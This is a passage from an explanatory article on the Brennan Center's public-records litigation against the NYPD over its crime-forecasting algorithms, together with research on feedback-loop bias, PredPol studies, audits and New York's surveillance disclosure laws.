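The largest gap was in the past forecasts. On April 30, 2019, Lesa Moore, who supervised FOIL litigation at the NYPD, swore that the forecasting tool does not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions". The department released some output maps and data but could not supply most of the forecasts that Jaffe had ordered it to hand over, and a court cannot order an agency to release records that do not exist. In 2017, the Center had given up its request for the algorithm in exchange for a request that the NYPD mostly could not fulfill, but the Center learned this only almost two years later.

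The Center also asked for attorney fees, which FOIL allows when a requester has "substantially prevailed" and the agency had no reasonable basis for its refusal. Merkel argued that the NYPD could not simply reject requests until someone proved "serious and willing to sue". Mbaye answered that the department received 14,000 requests a year and that finding records late did not show bad faith. Jaffe found that the NYPD had no reasonable basis for withholding the vendor agreements, but she postponed the question of fees until after her in camera review. The Center's timeline and case page cover the later orders but do not mention any award. The July 2018 order gave the Center a good claim to fees, and the two sides may have settled it privately or dropped it.

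### Later requests

On July 5, 2018, the day it lost its motion, the Brennan Center filed the new request that Jaffe had told it to make. It asked for every record fed into each of the six algorithms, for training or forecasting, from January 2013 or the date of first use through December 2017. The Center has not published any response from the NYPD, and its timeline omits the request.

The Brennan Center sued the department again in November 2023, this time over records on social media monitoring. According to its *Verified Petition* (2023), the NYPD had refused to release records on how it collected people's account information and watched for protests online. The Center had requested them in January 2020, according to the *Stipulation of Partial Settlement* (2024), which resolved part of the case. The records the NYPD then released were heavily redacted, and in April 2025 the Brennan Center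 (2025) asked the court either to order less redacted copies or to inspect a sample in private.

The dispute resembles the earlier one. The NYPD had labeled many of its redactions as protecting personal privacy, including one that hid which *Daily Mail* article officers had been reading. When the Center challenged them, the department claimed up to four more exemptions for the same passages. The Brennan Center's *Petitioner's Reply Memorandum of Law* (2025) cites the rule Jaffe applied in 2017, that a court considers only the grounds an agency gave at the time. The brief, dated June 20, 2025, is the latest filing the Center has posted, and the Center has not reported a ruling.

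## The Center's arguments and the evidence, 2016 to 2026

By early September 2016, about three weeks after the NYPD rejected its appeal, the Brennan Center had joined a coalition opposed to the way police were using crime forecasts. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights organized the coalition, according to Common Dreams' *Sounding the Alarm on Predictive Policing* (2016). The coalition's 17 groups signed a statement on six ways that forecasting threatened civil rights. Upturn, a research group that helped draft the statement, reported at the same time that at least 20 of the 50 largest American police departments had used a forecasting system. Chicago was the only place where Upturn could find any policy on how police should use such a system.

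The Brennan Center was more measured in its 2020 explainer, giving arguments for and against forecasting without calling for a ban. It was concerned that forecasts could repeat the racial bias in old police data, that there was too little information to tell whether they reduced crime, and that departments disclosed too little about them. Levinson-Waldman added that community groups "are not actively pushing for predictive policing" as a way to serve their neighborhoods.

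Since then the Center has widened its argument to AI in policing generally. According to a summary, Levinson-Waldman and Dyson's *The Dangers of Unregulated AI in Policing* (2025) discusses forecasting and software that analyzes social media, and warns of biased results and bulk data collection. *Fighting Pre-Crime* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, cites the Center's researchers on how police could abuse software that combines many sources of data about a person. Levinson-Waldman worried in Kiowa County Press' *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* that AI tools could "supercharge" surveillance and enforcement. The NYPD's forecasts rank squares of land, so the Center's older objections apply to them more directly than its newer objections do.

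### Bias and the feedback loop

The bias argument usually rests on a feedback loop. If police make many arrests in a neighborhood because they patrol it heavily, software that learns from arrests ranks it as high-risk, and commanders send more patrols. The extra officers see more offenses and make more arrests, which go into the data. The next forecast ranks the neighborhood even higher, even if crime is no more common there than elsewhere.

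In 2018 the computer scientist Danielle Ensign and colleagues modeled this loop with an urn of colored balls. Red balls stand for neighborhood A and black balls for neighborhood B. Each day the police draw a ball, patrol the matching neighborhood, and put the ball back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same color. Let p be the share of red balls, and let λ_A and λ_B be the chances that a patrol finds a crime in each place. The average number of balls added per day is then:

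red: p × λ_A  black: (1 − p) × λ_B

Suppose a patrol has a 10 percent chance of finding a crime in either neighborhood, but 80 of the first 100 balls are red, for neighborhood A, because of past policing. On average the urn gains 0.08 red balls and 0.02 black balls a day. The ratio stays at four to one, so the new data seem to confirm the old. If A has even slightly more crime than B, the share of red balls drifts toward 100 percent, and in the long run almost every patrol goes to A.

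The feedback loop depends on police finding the crimes themselves. If residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby, and only those reports add balls, two neighborhoods with equal crime and equal reporting will add balls at the same rate, and the early imbalance will fade. Drug offenses seldom have a victim who calls the police, so officers usually have to find them, but police learn of burglaries mostly from residents' reports.

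That difference matters for the best-known demonstration of the loop. In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac put drug crime records from Oakland, California, into PredPol's published algorithm. According to The Markup, a news organization that investigates technology, the algorithm would have disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighborhoods, although surveys show that people of all races use drugs at similar rates. The experiment is good evidence against forecasting drug crime from police records, but much weaker evidence about burglary or car theft.

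The NYPD says in its defense that it uses complaints, shootings and 911 calls, but not arrests. If that is true, its forecasts leave out the main input that drives the feedback loop. But the data still reflect some police judgment, such as the gang and motive labels the NYPD uses in its shootings forecasts. Officers who come across a robbery or an assault on patrol can also write the complaint themselves.

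Because the software highlights only the top ten boxes in a precinct, a few such records could affect which boxes it highlights. For example, two boxes might be tied for tenth place, each with ten crimes reported by residents. If extra patrols in the highlighted box find two more crimes, its count rises to 12 and it stays highlighted. It would stay highlighted even if residents had reported 11 crimes in the other box. The effect is limited, because a box with 13 reports would still overtake it, and patrols that deter crime would lower its count.

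The same design gives every precinct ten boxes for each type of crime, regardless of how much crime it has. The software therefore cannot shift patrols between precincts, such as from a mostly white one to a mostly Black one, although it can concentrate them on particular blocks within a precinct. Department leaders still decide how many officers each precinct has.

Removing arrests does not make the data neutral, however. In a 2019 study, Rashida Richardson, Jason Schultz and Kate Crawford made a broader argument about "dirty data", their term for data shaped by corrupt, biased or unlawful police practices. The term covers manipulated crime statistics as well as discriminatory enforcement. According to Criminal Legal News, the study focused on Chicago, New Orleans and Maricopa County, Arizona, and concluded that forecasting in places with long histories of unlawful policing carried "elevated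 risks" of biased predictions. This finding does not measure how much bad data changed any particular forecast.

A federal court ruled against the NYPD's stop-and-frisk practices in 2013, around the time the department was developing its forecasts, and a court-appointed monitor still oversees the department. But unlawful stops would directly distort the forecasts only if data on stops were an input, and the department's description of its data does not include them. The Center could not check that description because the NYPD has not released the input data.

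Complaints have a different weakness, which Charlotte Gill of George Mason University raised at a workshop reported in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). If residents are worried about a problem but do not call the police, it does not appear in official data. A neighborhood that distrusts the police may look safer than it is, and forecasts would lead police to send too few patrols there, the opposite of the bias critics usually fear.

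### What the studies of PredPol found

The largest independent study of real forecasts is The Markup's 2021 analysis. Reporters found PredPol's files on an unsecured server and downloaded 7.8 million predictions for 70 jurisdictions. They limited the analysis to 38 American police agencies with at least six months of data, which left more than 5.9 million predictions. They matched each prediction to a census block group, an area of roughly 600 to 3,000 people, and compared the residents of the block groups with the most and the fewest predictions.

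In 20 of the 38 jurisdictions, most white residents lived in block groups that PredPol targeted less than the median or not at all. The same was true of Black residents in only four jurisdictions and of Latino residents in seven. In 27 jurisdictions, the most-targeted block groups had a higher share of low-income households than the jurisdiction as a whole. Block groups are much larger than PredPol's 500-foot boxes, so the reporters also checked individual blocks in 131 block groups whose populations had changed little since 2010. In nearly 66 percent of those block groups, predictions clustered on the blocks with the most Black or Latino residents.

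These numbers show that the burden of PredPol's forecasts fell unequally, but not why. The main comparison, between forecasts and census data, cannot separate biased records from real differences in how often people are victims of crime. The arrest data also gave little support to the feedback loop. In the 11 departments that supplied them, arrest rates in a predicted area were about the same on days with and without a prediction. Officers may have ignored the forecasts, but almost no department would release records that could show whether they did.

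PredPol's founders have published on both sides of the question. In a Los Angeles trial, co-founders Brantingham and George Mohler, with Matthew Valasik, compared arrests when software chose the hot spots with arrests when human analysts did. The Markup reported that they found about the same overall rate of arrests of people of color either way. The founders' involvement is a reason for caution but not for dismissing the result. The comparison is a larger limit, because if the analysts' maps were already biased, software could match them and be equally biased.

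Another 2018 study, led by one of PredPol's founders, estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents one and a half to two and a half times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap with some loss of accuracy, but the company declined to adopt it. Its chief executive told The Markup that the change would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods" with the most victims.

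His answer shows that the disagreement is about what extra patrols do. If they protect people, residents of high-crime areas have a claim to more of them, and equalizing patrols by race would leave some victims worse off. If they mainly produce stops and arrests for minor offenses, even an accurate forecast leads police to burden those residents. The Markup cites evidence of such a burden in New York, a 2019 study of an NYPD program called Operation Impact, which sent large numbers of officers to hot spots. The study found that the program lowered the educational performance of Black boys from those neighborhoods. Good data would not have prevented that, since the harm came from what happened after police chose the places.

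### Forecasting crime and reducing it

A correct forecast may not prevent crime. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told the National Academies workshop that a prediction may lead police to observe more crime and make more arrests without reducing crime. The effect is also hard to measure. Gill pointed out that residents who come to trust the police may report more crimes, so a successful program can look like a failure in the official figures.

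Early results for PredPol were encouraging. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favors limited government, reviewed them in a series on policing strategies. After Atlanta tried the software in two zones in 2013, crime fell by 8 percent in one and 9 percent in the other, while rising in the zones without the software. In 2015, Mohler and colleagues reported field trials in Los Angeles and in Kent, England, in which the software outperformed analysts' maps and modestly reduced crime. Several of the researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

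Independent tests have been less favorable. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran a randomized evaluation of a predictive model in Shreveport, Louisiana. According to the R Street Institute's summary, the model made no meaningful difference to property crime in the test areas compared with similar areas. In Los Angeles, the police department's inspector general said there was too little data to show that PredPol reduced crime, and the department dropped it in 2020. Shreveport's model is more comparable to New York's because both police departments built their own, but the two models used different statistical methods.

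In 2023, The Markup checked about 23,600 predictions that PredPol, by then called Geolitica, had made for Plainfield, New Jersey. According to R Street, the predictions almost never matched a reported crime. But few forecasts come true when the map boxes they cover are small and crimes are rare, and the same would hold for the NYPD's forecasts of shootings. To judge Plainfield's forecasts fairly, one would also need to know the success rate of boxes chosen at random or from an ordinary hot-spot map.

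According to the Brennan Center's timeline, NYPD analysts discussed counting true positives, false positives and false negatives in the vendor test in January 2016. But the department's 2017 paper reported only hit rates for its own algorithm.

Good studies of place-based forecasting are still scarce. R Street describes a 2024 review that screened 161 studies and found only six that met the highest standard, which required a randomized field test that also checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. R Street recommends that police "adopt with caution" and prefers risk terrain modeling, an open method that forecasts risk from features such as bus stops, liquor stores and vacant properties. Evaluations in several cities, including Newark and Kansas City, found that crime fell when police and their partners acted on the method's forecasts.

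At the National Academies workshop, the criminologist Nancy La Vigne gave an example from Newark. Maps showed that gun violence clustered around bodegas, residents interviewed owners and customers to find out why, and the project then installed lighting. Certain violent crimes decreased. This is a more attractive use of a forecast than sending a patrol car, but the lighting or the interviews may have caused the decrease. Trials that combine a forecast with a new response cannot show how much the forecast added.

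R Street similarly concedes that, across the field, it is hard to isolate what an algorithm adds "beyond a well-drawn pin map". The NYPD's own test results for robberies support this, and no one has yet published a trial of whether the department's forecasts made anyone in New York safer.

### Missing policies and audits

When the Center asked for the policy that governed the forecasts, the NYPD gave it the *Public Security Privacy Guidelines* from 2009. The guidelines limit who may use the Domain Awareness System and how the department disposes of stored data. They date from well before the system had a forecasting tool. They might stop an officer from misusing a database, but they were written for stored surveillance data and offer no guidance on how much weight a commander should give a forecast or what an officer may do in a highlighted box.

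The guidelines did require audits, so Merkel argued at the 2017 hearing that audits of the forecasts must exist, according to the New York Supreme Court transcript. The NYPD certified that it had found no audits of the forecasts, which it used to help deploy officers across the city, and Judge Jaffe accepted the certification. Merkel's inference was reasonable but not certain, because the department could have audited searches of DAS without examining the forecasts.

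An outside audit would now be difficult too. According to the Brennan Center's explainer, the NYPD doesn't save its forecasts or log who creates or views them. Without saved forecasts, nobody can compare the highlighted boxes with the race of the residents, as The Markup did for PredPol, or check whether patrols followed the software. Storage is not a plausible obstacle, because ten boxes for each of six crimes in 77 precincts come to 4,620 boxes, which is little data for a system that holds license plate reads for a whole city.

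### Forecasts and police stops

The missing records also affect the Center's constitutional argument. The Fourth Amendment requires an officer to have reasonable suspicion that a person is involved in a crime before stopping them. The Center fears that officers will use a forecast to help meet that standard. At the hearing, Mbaye had relied on judges to review such stops afterward.

Jaffe asked her whether that review would let a defendant obtain information about the algorithm at a Mapp hearing, where a New York court decides whether police obtained evidence lawfully. Mbaye, who stressed that she did not practice criminal law, said that an officer asked why he was there could properly cite the forecast. But the NYPD does not save its forecasts, so the defense cannot check that answer, as Mbaye's safeguard requires.

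Elizabeth Joh, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told the National Academies workshop that reasonable suspicion depends on the totality of the circumstances, a deliberately flexible test that already lets courts consider tips and informants. She expected judges to treat forecasts as one more factor in that test. Joh also described an officer who keeps returning to an area because he remembers earlier predictions for it. No current forecast would support that choice, and a log of forecasts alone would not reveal it.

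A forecast gives very little reason to suspect any one person in a box, so the greater danger is probably indirect. Officers who expect trouble may see ordinary behavior as suspicious and cite it to justify a stop, without ever mentioning the forecast.

### What New York now requires

The city's main disclosure law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology (POST) Act of 2020, requires the NYPD to publish policies on the impact and use of its surveillance technologies after taking public comments on a draft. *New York City Police Department Surveillance Technology* (Díaz, 2019), written for the Center the year before the Act passed, charted the department's tools, their effects and the policies on their use. The department's policy on its Domain Awareness System (DAS) now covers rules of use, security, data retention and sharing with outside bodies. The latest revision, *Domain Awareness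 System (DAS)* (NYPD, 2026), is dated February 4, 2026, and was made in response to Local Law 56, a 2025 amendment to the Act.

A separate city law from 2022 requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year. Alex Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the NYPD, writes in *How To Deploy AI To Improve Policing in New York* (2026) that the resulting inventory is uneven, including facial recognition and ShotSpotter but omitting license plate readers and a trial of software that reviews body camera footage. The NYPD announced that trial in 2023 and has published no results.

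Disclosure can work better than it did for the 2016 forecasting trial, when the Center needed a lawsuit and almost three years to get the records. Under the POST Act, the police department ran a public, month-long trial of scanners meant to find guns on people entering the subway. New Yorkers learned within months that the scanners had found 12 knives and no guns, and had given 118 false alarms.

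Neither law bans forecasting. Santa Cruz, California, PredPol's home city, banned it in 2020, according to the R Street Institute. The European Union has banned systems that predict crime by profiling individuals. That ban would not cover the NYPD's ranking of places.

It is uncertain whether the NYPD still uses its forecasts. The department described the tool in the present tense in its April 2019 affidavit, and the Center did the same a year later. Jessica Tisch, the police commissioner in early 2026, co-wrote the 2017 paper that presented the algorithms, but that is not evidence that the department still runs them. Chohlas-Wood reports that, as of March 2025, the NYPD's official position was that it had not permanently adopted any new AI system since Patternizr, a tool he helped develop for linking related crimes. The forecasts are older than Patternizr, so this position does not show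 whether they are still in use. The 2026 DAS policy and the city's annual inventory are the obvious places to check, but the inventory has such gaps that a tool's absence from it would not prove that the department had retired the tool.
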